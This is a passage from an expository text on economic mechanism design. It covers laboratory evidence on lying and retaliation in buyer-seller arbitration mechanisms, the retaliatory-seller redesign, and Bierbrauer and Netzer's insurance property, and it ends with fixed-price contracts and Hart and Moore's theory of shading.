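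Experience does not necessarily correct buyers' fear of how sellers will respond to the truth, because a buyer who lies in every round never sees that response. In the follow-up, 27 percent of buyers lied in each of the last ten rounds, and they told almost two-thirds of all the lies.

In four further sessions, Aghion and colleagues showed that the fear causes lies by preventing sellers from challenging a report of 70. A contract could include this rule because it depends only on what the buyer reports. With only two possible values, a report of 70 can never be an understatement. Lies fell by about 16 percentage points, and to 7 percent among participants who had already played ten rounds with less reliable information. The simpler rule has limited use because it can work, roughly, only if just one party's preferences depend on the unverifiable facts or if both parties' preferences vary together.

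### When the parties might disagree about the value

In the tests described so far, both sides knew exactly what the good was worth. Aghion and colleagues made this information slightly unreliable by filling one container with mostly red balls and another with mostly blue ones. The red container was worth 70 to the buyer and the blue one 20. Each player saw one ball drawn from the container on sale. With 5 percent noise, 19 of the 20 balls were red in the red container and blue in the blue one.

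Even this much uncertainty breaks the honest equilibrium in theory. Suppose a buyer sees a blue ball and honestly reports 20, and the seller challenges him. If he thinks she challenges only when she has seen a red ball, he concludes that one of the two draws is misleading and that either is equally likely to be wrong. The good is now worth 45 to him on average, so he accepts the counter-offer of 25. The seller can therefore make money by challenging him even when she has also seen a blue ball, so she no longer challenges only lies.

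In the experiment, buyers who saw a red ball lied by reporting 20 in 46 percent of cases with 5 percent noise and 52 percent with 10 percent noise. Sellers who saw a blue ball challenged about a fifth of the reports of 20, compared with 5 percent when the information was perfect. Buyers lied about as often with 1 percent noise as with 5 percent. Businesses that sell custom-made goods probably have information with more than 1 percent noise.

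The selfish model doesn't predict these extra lies, even with noise. In the equilibrium that Aghion and colleagues consider most plausible, selfish buyers who see a red ball always report it honestly, and the extra trouble comes from sellers. Moderately vengeful buyers do lie in equilibrium, because noise again lets them retaliate at little loss to themselves. A buyer who has seen a blue ball and isn't sure what the good is worth may as well refuse the counter-offer if he wants revenge, and sellers who expect him to refuse will let more lies pass. The noise sessions therefore cannot separate the effect of poor information from the effect of retaliation, though the sessions with perfect information come much closer.

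### Revenge, envy and fear

The cost of refusing can explain why buyers in the two studies seem to respond differently to a justified challenge. Aghion and colleagues cite estimates, based on the data of Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, that buyers would give up between 0.17 and 0.46 to destroy one unit of a seller's money after a justified challenge. Buyers with such preferences would refuse when destroying a unit costs 0.02 and accept when it costs 0.60. The Low-Fine variant also fits, since hardly any buyers refused after the largest lie, when refusing cost them 0.58 per unit destroyed.

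Price alone doesn't show why buyers wanted to hurt sellers, because fixed spite or envy would produce the same pattern. A buyer who accepts the counter-offer after reporting 240 for a careful good loses 235, while the seller earns 375 after paying for her work. If he refuses, he loses 250 and she loses 370. Under Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, an envy weight of just over 0.03 is enough to make him refuse, compared with a weight above 1.5 in the experiment by Aghion and colleagues. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening could have tested for resentment by using dice to decide some of the challenges, as in the moonlighting game, but none of their variants did this.

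One piece of evidence points to reciprocity in particular. Two weeks before the main experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about how they respond to unkind treatment. After careful work, buyers who scored above the median for negative reciprocity were 28.5 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie than those below it. After careless work, the difference was 12.5 points and not statistically significant. The scores did not predict which sellers would challenge, which fits the model, since revenge is expensive for sellers.

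The questionnaire predicts lying, but Fehr and colleagues did not use it to predict refusals, the act of revenge itself, because so few buyers accepted and because the buyers whom sellers challenged were not a random group. In the 2014 paper, they suggest that vengeful buyers lied more because they knew they would refuse and were confident that sellers would not challenge them. But the 28.5 points remain after controlling for what buyers said they expected sellers to do. Either the four possible answers were too coarse to capture buyers' confidence, or vengeful buyers minded a challenge less because they looked forward to retaliating.

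Fear and revenge also call for different remedies. A buyer who doubts the seller's good sense needs a simpler mechanism, and earlier experiments support this. Aghion and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas tested a mechanism devised by Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima. Versions with 8 and 12 stages, which should have made truth-telling the best choice, did worse than a 4-stage version that should not have. In 2002 Elena Katok, Sefton and Yavas compared versions in which players moved simultaneously with versions in which they took turns, and concluded that people work through only a few steps of backward reasoning. Aghion and colleagues therefore chose a mechanism that needs only two steps.

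Maskin suggested to Aghion and colleagues that the buyer's fear might matter less outside the laboratory, because people who write their own contract can discuss beforehand how they will use it. That discussion might well convince a buyer that an honest report is safe. It would do less to reassure a seller deciding whether to challenge a lie, because even if the buyer promised to accept the counter-offer, he would be only 15 better off for keeping his word.

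## A redesign that gives the seller a reason to retaliate

Under the original mechanism, revenge costs the buyer little because he has already paid his fine, but it is expensive for the seller because she hasn't yet paid hers. A small lie also gives her little reason to be angry, since a report of 240 for a good worth 260 costs her only 15. Fehr and colleagues redesigned it as the retaliatory-seller mechanism, in which the seller pays her fine before deciding whether to challenge.

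### Two reports and an early fine

The rules now ask both sides for a report:

1. The buyer and the seller report the value at the same time, without seeing each other's report. If the reports match, they trade at the price for that value.
2. If the reports differ, the seller pays a fine, whoever was wrong. She then decides whether to challenge the buyer's report. If she doesn't, they trade at the price for his report.
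3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine and receives a counter-offer slightly above the value he reported. If he accepts, the seller receives the new price and his fine, but she doesn't get her own fine back. If he refuses, there is no trade.

To compare this with the original, keep the same prices and counter-offers and set both fines at 250. These are the material payoffs when the good is worth 260, again leaving out the 120 the seller has spent on careful work:

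| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Both report 260** | 70 | 190 |
| **He reports 240, she reports 260, no challenge** | 85 | −75 |
| **He reports 240, she reports 260, challenge, accepts** | −235 | 245 |
| **He reports 240, she reports 260, challenge, refuses** | −250 | −250 |

Selfish players still tell the truth because the buyer has no reason to lie. If he lied and the seller challenged him, he would accept the counter-offer to save 15. The seller would therefore challenge and get 245 instead of −75.

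If the seller reports honestly, the reports can differ only if the buyer lies. His lie costs her 265 instead of 15 unless she challenges it, so she has a grievance when the designer wants her to act.

The early fine also makes acting on the grievance cheaper. Suppose the seller is sure that the buyer will refuse the counter-offer. Her fine is gone whatever she does, so a challenge costs her only the 175 she would have received for the good, instead of 425. It still costs the buyer 335. She challenges if

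335ψ > 175

or if ψ exceeds about 0.52, compared with 1.27 before. The buyer's revenge becomes slightly more expensive. By refusing, he gives up 15 to take 495 from her instead of 745, because she has already lost her own 250. His cutoff rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

For a true value v and a lower report r, the new cutoffs are:

Buyer: (v − c(r)) / (c(r) + F_B)

Seller: p(r) / (v − p(r) + F_B)

Neither contains the seller's fine F_S, so 0.52 and 0.03 hold whatever its size, provided the buyer's fine is 250.

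If F_S is zero, the original formulas reduce to the same two expressions. So in the model, abolishing the seller's fine would help as much as charging it early, and selfish players never needed the fine anyway. The difference should be in how angry the seller is, but the model cannot capture this because a seller who expects a refusal is already fully aggrieved under the original rules. If people resent a loss of 265 more than a loss of 15, as they do in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory, the redesign should work better than its cutoffs suggest. The original without the seller's fine would be a useful comparison, but none of the variants described earlier removed only her fine.

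### How vindictive the seller must be

With the buyer's fine at 250, the cutoffs for a good worth 260 change as follows:

| Report | Buyer refuses if ψ exceeds: original | New | Seller challenges despite certain refusal if ψ exceeds: original | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| 160 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 120 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

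For a report of 120, anyone vindictive enough to refuse as a buyer would now also challenge as a seller. For smaller lies, probably many people would still refuse as buyers but not challenge as sellers. If both players have a ψ of 0.25, the buyer can safely report 160, up from 120 under the original rules. The seller expects this and reports 160 too, to avoid the fine. She then gets 115 for work that cost her 120, so she would do better to work carelessly.

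A designer can close the gap by raising the buyer's fine. With a fine of 1,000, the seller's cutoff for a report of 240 falls to 0.16, so a seller with a ψ of 0.25 would challenge every lie. The original mechanism with equal fines could not do this, since her cutoff for that lie never fell below 1. But a buyer who is challenged by mistake, or who refuses out of spite, loses four times as much.

Fehr and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison in their Proposition 2. It compares an original mechanism with a retaliatory-seller mechanism that has the same fines, prices and counter-offers, where both work for selfish players. Whenever truth-telling is an equilibrium of the original, it is also an equilibrium of the new one. For some retaliatory types, such as a pair who both have a ψ of 0.6, it is an equilibrium only of the new one. The buyer stays honest if, for every lie he might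 tell, either he would accept the counter-offer or the seller would challenge him even though he would refuse it. The new rules raise his cutoff and lower hers for every possible lie, so both conditions become easier to meet.

### Agreeing on a lie

Proposition 2 is about partial implementation. It guarantees that an honest equilibrium exists for more kinds of people, but it doesn't rule out dishonest equilibria, and Proposition 3 shows that the new rules can create them.

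The example behind Proposition 3 allows only two values, 240 and 260, and uses a fine of 250 for the buyer and 100 for the seller. Suppose the good is worth 260, the buyer's ψ is 0.5 and the seller's is 1. Under the original rules, the seller would challenge a report of 240 even though the buyer would refuse the counter-offer, because her ψ is above 0.82, her cutoff with the smaller fine. The buyer knows this, so he tells the truth in every equilibrium.

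Under the new rules, suppose instead that each expects the other to report 240. If the seller also reports 240, she gets 175. If she reports 260, she pays the fine, challenges him in anger and ends with −100 when he refuses. Reporting 240 gives her only 15 less than the honest price would, so her aggrievement when she makes her report is at most 15/100, or 0.15. At that level she would contradict him only if her ψ were above about 5.5. The buyer has no complaint, as he gets 85 instead of 70. Both therefore report 240, as each expected the other to do.

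The anger that is supposed to protect the seller comes only after she has paid the fine, and she can avoid the fine by repeating the lie. A larger fine for the seller makes this worse. With the buyer's fine at 250, a seller's fine above 320 would lead even a selfish seller to repeat a report of 240. Under the original rules she doesn't have to guess the buyer's report, because she sees it before she acts.

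The two slips of paper had the same weakness, and a mechanism with that weakness cannot achieve full implementation. Even a lie this small would remove the seller's reason to take care, given the costs used in the experiments. If she gets 175 for careful work, she keeps 55, exactly what she would earn from careless work and an honest price of 85.

### The new mechanism in the laboratory

Fehr and colleagues tested the retaliatory-seller mechanism with ordinary instructions and again with the intense training that they had used for the original. Each test covered 400 trades over ten rounds. With ordinary instructions, 70 percent of sellers worked carefully, compared with 57 percent under the original rules. After careful work, small lies fell from 54 to 7 percent. With intense training, the new mechanism did far better still:

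| | Original, intense training | New, ordinary instructions | New, intense training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sellers who worked carefully** | 78% | 70% | 92% |
| **Buyers who told the truth after careful work** | 66% | 75% | 94% |
| **Buyers who told a small lie after careful work** | 19% | 7% | 3% |
| **Counter-offers refused after an understatement of careful work** | 49% | 25% | 17% |
| **All trades that ended in a refusal** | 10% | 19% | 3.5% |
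| **Average joint earnings, leaving out fines** | 105 | 87 | 130 |

Sellers challenged more often under the redesign. With ordinary instructions, they challenged 44 of the 47 buyers who understated the value of careful work and whose reports differed from the seller's. With intense training, they challenged 18 of 19. Under the original rules, sellers had challenged about a quarter of small lies after careful work with ordinary instructions, and 72 percent with intense training.

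Buyers also refused fewer counter-offers, which is harder to explain. In the model, their cutoff for the smallest lie rises only from 0.02 to 0.03, and most people who retaliate at all would pay more than that. Part of the explanation for the ordinary sessions is that at least 28 of those 47 lies were large, and refusing after a large lie is expensive. Buyers may also have found it harder to resent a challenge when their own lie had just cost the seller a fine. The 17 percent is a rough figure because the trained sessions had only 18 counter-offers.

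The last row of the table is calculated from the counts of effort and refusals, using the values and costs in the original experiment. Fines of 250 on each side would have reduced the average in the trained sessions from 130 to about 94. The original mechanism, with the same training and fines, left pairs with 54.5.

In the abstract, Fehr and colleagues credit the new mechanism with high rates of truth-telling and efficiency, which fairly describes the trained sessions. But with ordinary instructions, wasted goods alone reduced average earnings to 87, below the 90 that pairs could have earned without a mechanism, and fines reduced earnings further.

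Buyers who understated the good's value caused little of that waste. Of the 76 refusals in the ordinary sessions, 63 came after the buyer had told the truth or overstated the value. In many of these cases the seller had misreported. After careless work, for example, 48 of 122 sellers claimed that the good was worth more than it was. Once the reports differed and the seller had paid her fine, she should have accepted a buyer's report that was truthful or too high. But sellers challenged in 69 of 131 such cases, and nearly all the buyers sensibly refused to pay more than the good was worth to them.

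The early fine may have encouraged these challenges, because it makes unjustified challenges cheaper for the seller, as well as justified ones. With fines of 250, challenging an honest report of 260 used to cost a seller 1.38 for each unit the buyer lost, and now costs her 0.59. For an honest report of 120, the cost falls from 1.18 to 0.30. The model's measure of aggrievement also doesn't depend on whose report was false, so a seller who caused the disagreement counts as fully aggrieved. Confusion is another possible explanation. Training made disagreements much rarer, which suggests that many of the false reports were mistakes. But sellers still challenged in 13 of the 22 cases where trained participants disagreed and the buyer had not understated the value.

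The agreed lies of Proposition 3 hardly appeared. With ordinary instructions, at most 12 of 277 pairs can have agreed on a false value after careful work. In the trained sessions, only 4 of 366 sellers misreported the value of careful work, so at most 4 pairs can have agreed on a false one. Participants met a new partner in every round and had no way to settle on a shared lie. A buyer and seller who deal with each other for years might find it easier to agree on one.

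### When honest reports can differ

A fine for disagreement is based on the assumption that two honest people will agree. In the experiment by Aghion and colleagues with red and blue balls, 5 percent noise meant that the buyer and the seller would see different colours about one time in ten. Under the retaliatory-seller rules, an honest seller would then pay a fine even though the buyer had honestly reported what he saw, and she would probably blame him.

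*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, recounts a proof by Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors that arbitrarily small doubts about what everyone knows can create bad equilibria in any multi-stage mechanism, unless the outcome the designer wants satisfies a condition called Maskin monotonicity. Under this condition, if an outcome is the right one in one situation, it must also be the right one in any other situation where everyone likes it at least as well as before compared with each alternative.

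A price that rises with the value of the good fails this test. The intended outcome is trade at 85 when the good is worth 120. When it is worth 260, the buyer likes trading at 85 even more, and the seller's preferences over money are unchanged. Under the condition, the price would therefore have to stay at 85, and the seller would have no reason to take care.

*Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a class of two-stage mechanisms called Simultaneous Report mechanisms. Tom Wilkening worked on both these and the retaliatory-seller mechanism. When everyone knows the true situation, the new mechanisms fully implement any social choice function under initial rationalizability. This concept assumes that players act sensibly, and that they begin by believing that the others will too, that the others believe the same of them, and so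 on. It doesn't require them to predict one another's choices correctly, and it allows them to believe anything after a surprise. Because the result covers every outcome consistent with such reasoning, it also rules out agreed lies among players who reason this way.

Chen and colleagues also prove that their mechanisms withstand small amounts of uncertainty about the true situation. Given the earlier impossibility result, this guarantee presumably covers only some kinds of small uncertainty. In their experiments, a Simultaneous Report mechanism was good at inducing honest reports with and without such uncertainty. It also led to efficient investment in a hold-up problem where both parties had to invest, which is harder than the case where only the seller chooses her effort. It produced more honesty and efficiency than several other mechanisms from the literature. Participants were willing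 to use it when they had the choice, whereas buyers had dismissed the original arbitration mechanism more often than not.

When Chen and colleagues summarize what their mechanisms can withstand, they mention uncertainty and "a wide variety of reasoning processes and behavioral assumptions", but they don't single out retaliation. The experiments are encouraging because laboratory participants can get angry. A proof that covers vengeful players would need something more, since a player who reasons perfectly may still choose to lose 15 to make the other side lose 495.

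## Mechanisms in which no player can change another's payoff

The retaliatory-seller mechanism uses one person's anger to counter another's. A designer could instead choose rules under which a player's report can't change the other player's payoff, so an angry player has no way to hurt the other. Bierbrauer and Netzer worked out when such rules exist. Their results are encouraging for strangers who each know only their own valuation, and much less so for a buyer and seller who both know what a good is worth but can't prove it to a judge.

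### The insurance property

Bierbrauer and Netzer consider two players who each have a private type, such as a valuation or a cost. The types are independent, and everyone knows how likely each one is. Besides their material payoffs, players care about intentions:

U₁ = π₁ + y₁·k₁·k₂

Here π₁ is player 1's expected material payoff, k₁ is his kindness to player 2, and k₂ is her kindness to him as he sees it. Bierbrauer and Netzer measure kindness from the same midpoint as Rabin does, but in units of money. The weight y₁ measures how strongly player 1 reciprocates. The designer doesn't know y₁, so the mechanism has to work whether it is zero, very small or very large.

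To define the insurance property, take a buyer who always reports truthfully. For each report r the seller might make, work out his expected payoff, averaging over his own possible valuations v. The difference between the best and the worst of these averages is

Δ_B = max over r of E[π_B(v, r)] − min over r of E[π_B(v, r)]

The seller's Δ_S is defined in the same way. A mechanism has the insurance property if both are zero, so that each honest player is insured against whatever the other reports.

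Bierbrauer and Netzer's first theorem is that an incentive-compatible mechanism with this property has a truthful equilibrium for every pair of weights y₁ and y₂. In the proof, a plan for the seller lists the report she will make at each possible cost. To an honest buyer, any such plan is a mixture of reports, and since each report gives him the same expected payoff, so does every plan. The highest and lowest expected payoffs she could give him are therefore equal, their midpoint is what he actually gets, and her kindness is zero. By the same reasoning, his kindness to her is zero, even if he lies. The product k₁·k₂ then disappears from his utility, leaving only his material payoff, which he maximizes by telling the truth because the mechanism is incentive compatible.

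These mechanisms remove both the motive for revenge and the means. Removing the means is enough to make people with many other social preferences act selfishly. A spiteful buyer who subtracts 0.4 times the seller's payoff from his own subtracts the same amount whatever he reports, so his spite can't affect his choice. Bierbrauer and Netzer point out that models of altruism and inequity aversion also usually predict selfish behaviour from people who cannot affect anyone else's payoff.

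### Adjusting the payments in a sale

Suppose a buyer values a good at 20 or 100 and a seller can produce it at a cost of 0 or 80, with each type equally likely. They should trade unless the valuation is 20 and the cost is 80. As with Erika's piano, no rule can achieve this among selfish people if participation is voluntary and nobody subsidizes the trade. The smallest subsidy that makes it possible averages 5.

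One way to spend that subsidy is to give each of them 2.5 in every case and set the price at 25, 50 or 75, depending on the reports. If both are honest, the buyer and seller get these payoffs:

| | Seller's cost is 0 | Seller's cost is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's valuation is 20** | −2.5, 27.5 | 2.5, 2.5 (no trade) |
| **Buyer's valuation is 100** | 52.5, 52.5 | 27.5, −2.5 |

A buyer with a valuation of 100 has an expected payoff of 40 if he tells the truth. If he claims a valuation of 20, he buys the good for 25 from a low-cost seller and receives only the subsidy with a high-cost one, so his expected payoff is still 40. He can therefore hurt the seller at no cost to himself, since his lie lowers her expected payoff from 25 to 15.

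The buyer also has a reason to lie, at least in this model. An honest seller gives him 20 on average over all types. She could have given him 25 by always claiming a cost of 0, though that would have been expensive for her. The model judges her kindness against the midpoint, 22.5, so her honesty counts as unkind by 2.5. If he always claims the low valuation, her average payoff falls by 5 and his utility rises by 12.5 times y, his weight on reciprocity, so he lies whenever y is positive.

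Bierbrauer and Netzer repair the mechanism with a simple recipe. Work out what each type expected to earn under the old rules, and then set the payments so that an honest player of that type gets exactly that amount in every case:

new payment to player = old expected payoff of the reported type − value of the outcome to that type

Under the old rules the buyer expected 0 or 40, depending on his valuation, and the seller expected 40 or 0, depending on her cost. The new payments are therefore:

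| | Seller reports 0 | Seller reports 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer reports 20** | buyer pays 20, seller receives 40 | no trade, no payments |
| **Buyer reports 100** | buyer pays 60, seller receives 40 | buyer pays 60, seller receives 80 |

The decision to trade and the average payment for each report are the same as before, so no lie becomes more attractive to a selfish player. But a low-cost seller now gets 40 and a high-cost seller gets 0, whatever the buyer reports.

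The buyer still loses nothing on average by lying. With a valuation of 100, he can claim 20 and end up with either 80 or nothing, which again averages 40. The lie no longer hurts the seller, but it still prevents a worthwhile trade half the time, and the average loss of 10 now falls on whoever pays the subsidy.

### When the adjustment is available

The recipe works for any incentive-compatible mechanism in this setting, and it preserves each type's expected payoff, so anyone who was willing to take part before still is. It mainly requires an outsider who can cover temporary deficits. In the example, the outsider pays 20 in two of the four cases and collects 20 in another. The average cost is still 5, but two people trading on their own have nobody to cover the deficits.

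If the budget has to balance every time, the two players can use an older scheme, the expected externality mechanism, which has the insurance property and always leads to the efficient decision. Each player pays for the effect that his or her report is expected to have on the other. But people may not want to take part. In the example, a buyer with a valuation of 20 would have to pay the seller 50 even when they don't trade, and he would lose 45 on average. With more than two players, the scheme has the insurance property only under an additional symmetry condition.

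The adjusted payments also work only if everyone agrees about the odds. A buyer who thought the seller's cost was 60 percent likely to be 0 would expect 48 from claiming the low valuation and 40 from telling the truth. The original prices in the example have the same weakness. But some mechanisms make honest reporting the best choice whatever a player believes about the other's type, and the adjustment can remove this advantage. One such mechanism is the second-price auction, which Björn Bartling and Nick Netzer adjust in *An Externality-Robust Auction*.

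Bierbrauer and Netzer show that a designer largely cannot do without the insurance property if any player might be selfish, some might reciprocate strongly, and nobody can tell them apart. They consider outcomes that depend on people's valuations and costs but not on how much they reciprocate. Such an outcome requires reciprocal players to make the same reports as selfish players, whose reports never count as kind. If each player's payoff depends on the other's report, strong reciprocators will therefore use their reports to do harm. The designer has more freedom only if selfish players can be ruled out, for instance because the strength of everyone's reciprocity is known.

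### A test with buyers and sellers

*Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences* (Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea in the laboratory with 632 students in Cologne, using three treatments about trade and two about taxation. Both traders in each pair knew the buyer's valuation and the seller's cost, but the rules could depend only on what they reported. The traders therefore did not have to guess each other's type, but truth-telling had to be the best choice against every type, not just on average.

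The designer wants the highest expected profit for the seller. The best mechanism for selfish people makes a buyer with a high valuation almost indifferent between honesty and understatement. The experimenters left a difference of 0.02, so that a selfish buyer would have some reason to be honest. The rival mechanism is externality-free, meaning that an honest player's payoff doesn't depend on the other's report. The table gives the payoffs to the buyer and then the seller when the buyer's valuation is high and the seller reports honestly:

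| Mechanism and seller's cost | Buyer is honest | Buyer understates | Buyers who understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish-optimal, low cost** | 3.99, 6.65 | 3.97, 5.52 | 8 of 63 |
| **Selfish-optimal, high cost** | 3.08, 3.90 | 3.06, 3.56 | 10 of 63 |
| **Externality-free, low cost** | 3.43, 5.33 | 3.41, 5.33 | 1 of 64 |
| **Externality-free, high cost** | 3.43, 4.21 | 3.24, 4.21 | 2 of 64 |

The clearest comparison is between the two rows for low-cost sellers. A lie costs the buyer 0.02 in both, but it costs the seller 1.13 under the first mechanism and nothing under the second. Nearly all the lies disappeared when lying no longer hurt the seller, which is hard to explain by carelessness about two cents. Buyers with low valuations never lied, and sellers hardly ever did.

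It is less clear why the buyers lied. According to Bierbrauer and colleagues, Rabin's theory predicts that buyers will lie only when the seller's cost is high. A high-cost seller could have given the buyer 3.99 by claiming a low cost, so her honesty looks unkind. A low-cost seller's honesty already gives the buyer the better of his two possible payoffs, so he has nothing to resent. Yet buyers lied about equally often in both cases. Envy fits this better, since the seller earns more than the buyer in both cases and the lie narrows the gap. The result therefore supports insulating people from each other's reports, but it doesn't show that buyers lied because they resented the seller's intentions.

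Surprisingly few people lied. Under the arbitration mechanism, destroying one unit of the seller's payoff after a report of 240 cost about 0.02, and most buyers did it. It also cost about 0.02 in this experiment when the seller had low costs, but only 13 percent of buyers did it. However, the buyers in the arbitration experiment had just lost 250 because of the seller's challenge, while these buyers had at worst been given an unequal deal.

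### Better behaviour and lower profits

The externality-free mechanism did not earn more for the seller. To keep players from changing each other's payoffs, it has to reduce trade between a low-valuation buyer and a low-cost seller. The efficient quantity for that pair is 5 units, but they trade 3.5 under the selfish-optimal mechanism and 2 under the externality-free one. If everybody is honest, the seller's expected profit is 4.91 under the selfish-optimal mechanism and 4.77 under the externality-free one. If all high-valuation buyers understate their valuations, profit under the selfish-optimal mechanism falls to 4.54. The externality-free mechanism therefore earns more only if more than about 38 percent of high-valuation buyers understate, and just 14 percent did. Actual profits averaged 4.82 under the selfish-optimal mechanism and 4.77 under the externality-free one, a difference that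 was not statistically significant.

Bierbrauer and colleagues then built a hybrid mechanism. Since the only common lie was a buyer's understatement, they insulated the seller from the buyer's report and left the buyer exposed to the seller's. This requires changing only the payments the seller receives, not the quantities, and the budget balances on average. Lies fell significantly when the seller's cost was low, and profits rose to 4.90, significantly more than under either of the other mechanisms. Pollak (2017) concludes in *Essays on Mechanism Design & Industrial Organization* that a designer who knows where to expect lies can insulate people at those points and pay less for it. But the designer first has to find out where people lie, and a different group might lie elsewhere.

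### Taxing two people with different skills

In the taxation experiment, one person is highly skilled and the other isn't. Both know which is which, but the tax authority knows only that there is one of each. It wants to maximize the sum of their utilities, which depend on consumption and effort. The sum is largest when both consume the same amount and the skilled person produces more, so the skilled person is tempted to pose as unskilled.

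Under the approach of James Mirrlees, a person's tax depends only on his or her own income. That makes it externality-free, but it cannot reach the ideal. Thomas Piketty showed in 1993 that the authority can reach it by making each person's treatment depend on the other's report as well. If both claim to be unskilled, one of them must be lying, and the rules give both an outcome bad enough to deter the skilled person. The utilities in the experiment, listed for the unskilled person first, were as follows:

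| | Skilled person is honest | Skilled person understates | Skilled people who understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Piketty** | 3.98, 3.08 | 2.32, 3.06 | 21 of 126 |
| **Mirrlees** | 3.26, 3.72 | 3.26, 3.70 | 4 of 126 |

Under Piketty's rules, the skilled person is worse off than the unskilled one and can give up 0.02 to reduce the other's payoff by 1.66. About 17 percent of skilled participants did so. The sum of the two utilities averaged 6.78 under Piketty's rules and 6.93 under Mirrlees's, a significant difference.

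People lied about as often as in the trade experiment, yet here the externality-free mechanism did better. With honest reports, Piketty's selfish-optimal rules produce a total of 7.06, only 0.08 more than Mirrlees's externality-free rules, and each lie destroys 1.68. The advantage disappears if 5 percent of skilled people lie. In the trade experiment, the selfish-optimal mechanism started with a larger advantage and lost less from each lie. Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2017) say in the abstract of the journal version that robust mechanisms control behaviour better. Both experiments support this, but only in this one did better control outweigh the lower total under honest reports.

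### When both sides know what the good is worth

Once the buyer and seller in the hold-up problem both know the value of the good, they have no uncertainty to average over, so the insurance property has to hold separately for each value.

Suppose a contract is meant to pay the seller 190 for a good worth 260 and 85 for a good worth 120. If she reports honestly, the insurance property means her payoff can't depend on the buyer's report, so the difference between 190 and 85 must come from her own report. But then she would report 260 every time. The contract can keep her honest only by paying her the same for both goods, which gives her no reason to work carefully.

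Fehr and colleagues prove a more general result, their Proposition 4, for contracts in which the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives. If such a contract has the insurance property and both sides tell the truth, it must be a fixed-price contract. The price can depend on whether they trade, but not otherwise on the value or the cost. What else the contract can do depends on what might vary:

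| What can vary | What the contract can leave open |
|---|---|
| Only the buyer's value | The buyer may choose whether to trade |
| Only the seller's cost | The seller may choose whether to trade |
| Both | Nothing, so they always trade or never do |

Suppose production always costs the seller 100. The contract can give the buyer an option to buy, provided that he pays exactly 100 more if he buys than if he declines. The seller's payoff is then the same either way. If he had to pay 150 more, declining would leave her 50 worse off than if he bought, and he could decline out of spite. An option to sell works the same way, with the price set so that the buyer's payoff is the same whether or not she sells.

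If both the value and the cost can vary, no single price makes one side indifferent in every case. The sale with valuations of 20 and 100 and costs of 0 and 80 shows the conflict. By the argument about the seller's report, her payoff can depend only on her own cost, and his can depend only on his own valuation. With no outsider, the two payoffs must add up to the gains from trade:

| | Cost is 0 | Cost is 80 |
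|---|---|---|
| **Valuation is 20** | 20 | 0 |
| **Valuation is 100** | 100 | 20 |

Under these conditions, the two numbers on each diagonal must add up to the sum of all four payoffs, one for each valuation and one for each cost. The diagonal from top left to bottom right adds up to 40 and the other to 100, so efficient trade is impossible. Always trading at a fixed price would satisfy the conditions, but the seller would then make the good even when it costs 80 and is worth only 20 to the buyer.

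Bierbrauer and Netzer's adjusted payments avoid the conflict because an outsider makes up any imbalance in the payments. The expected externality mechanism balances the budget, but it insures each player against the other's behavior only on average over the player's own possible types. That isn't enough once both players know the types.

### Investments that a fixed price cannot reward

Proposition 4 matters most for investments that benefit the other side. Investments that benefit the investor, which Fehr and colleagues call self investments, are compatible with the insurance property. With a fixed price and guaranteed trade, for example, a seller who spends 10 to lower her own production cost by 30 keeps the whole saving, and a buyer who trains his staff to get more out of a machine keeps the extra value.

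A cross investment raises the other party's payoff. For example, the seller's careful work costs her 90 more and makes the good worth 140 more to the buyer. Other examples are a supplier's effort to fit a part to one customer's assembly line and a customer's effort to provide specifications that make the part cheaper to produce. No contract with the insurance property can reward the investor for these. Fehr and colleagues state this for problems in which both value and cost can vary, but the argument about the seller's report applies even if only the value can vary.

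The arbitration mechanism was meant to reward this kind of investment. To do so, it has to make the seller's income depend on what the buyer reports or how he responds to a counter-offer, and that dependence lets the buyer take revenge. Under the conditions of Proposition 4, a designer who wants careful work can make revenge more expensive or less tempting but cannot make it impossible.

### Anger that the rules do not reach

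The insurance property covers only the harm that players do to each other through their reports, and players may also resent the designer. Bierbrauer and Netzer imagine a headquarters that runs two merged firms, takes some revenue from them and cares how well each one does. If it takes more than it needs or favours one firm, the other may want revenge. Insulating the firms from each other doesn't prevent this, because an aggrieved firm can hurt headquarters by lowering its own payoff. In this version, which uses the expected externality mechanism with additional payments to or from headquarters, the firms will report honestly at every strength of reciprocity only if headquarters takes no more than it needs and the firms share the rest equally.

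A seller can also keep to the letter of a contract but do a worse job. Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory on this in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008). In their theory, each side feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows, and someone who gets less performs less well in ways no court can punish, which they call shading. The paper is also part of the background to the reference payoff that Fehr and colleagues use.

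Suppose a service is worth 100 to the buyer and usually costs the seller 40, but sometimes 70. If they fix the price at 50, neither can feel cheated over the price, but when the cost is 70 she refuses to trade and they miss out on a gain of 30. They could instead agree on a range from 50 to 80 and settle the price later. At the usual cost, she hopes for 80 and he hopes for 50, so their disappointments add up to 30 whatever price they choose. If each unit of disappointment leads to 0.25 of damage through shading, they lose 7.5. When the cost is 70, only prices from 70 to 80 are feasible, so their disappointments add up to 10 and they lose 2.5. The range is better than the fixed price only if the high cost is more than about 21 percent likely.

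This gives a reason to prefer rigid prices that has nothing to do with reports. It also shows the same kind of drawback, because a price that leaves nothing to argue about can't adjust when adjusting would be useful. Hart and Moore's fixed price differs from the contract of Proposition 4 because in their theory either side can refuse to trade, which can hurt the other.

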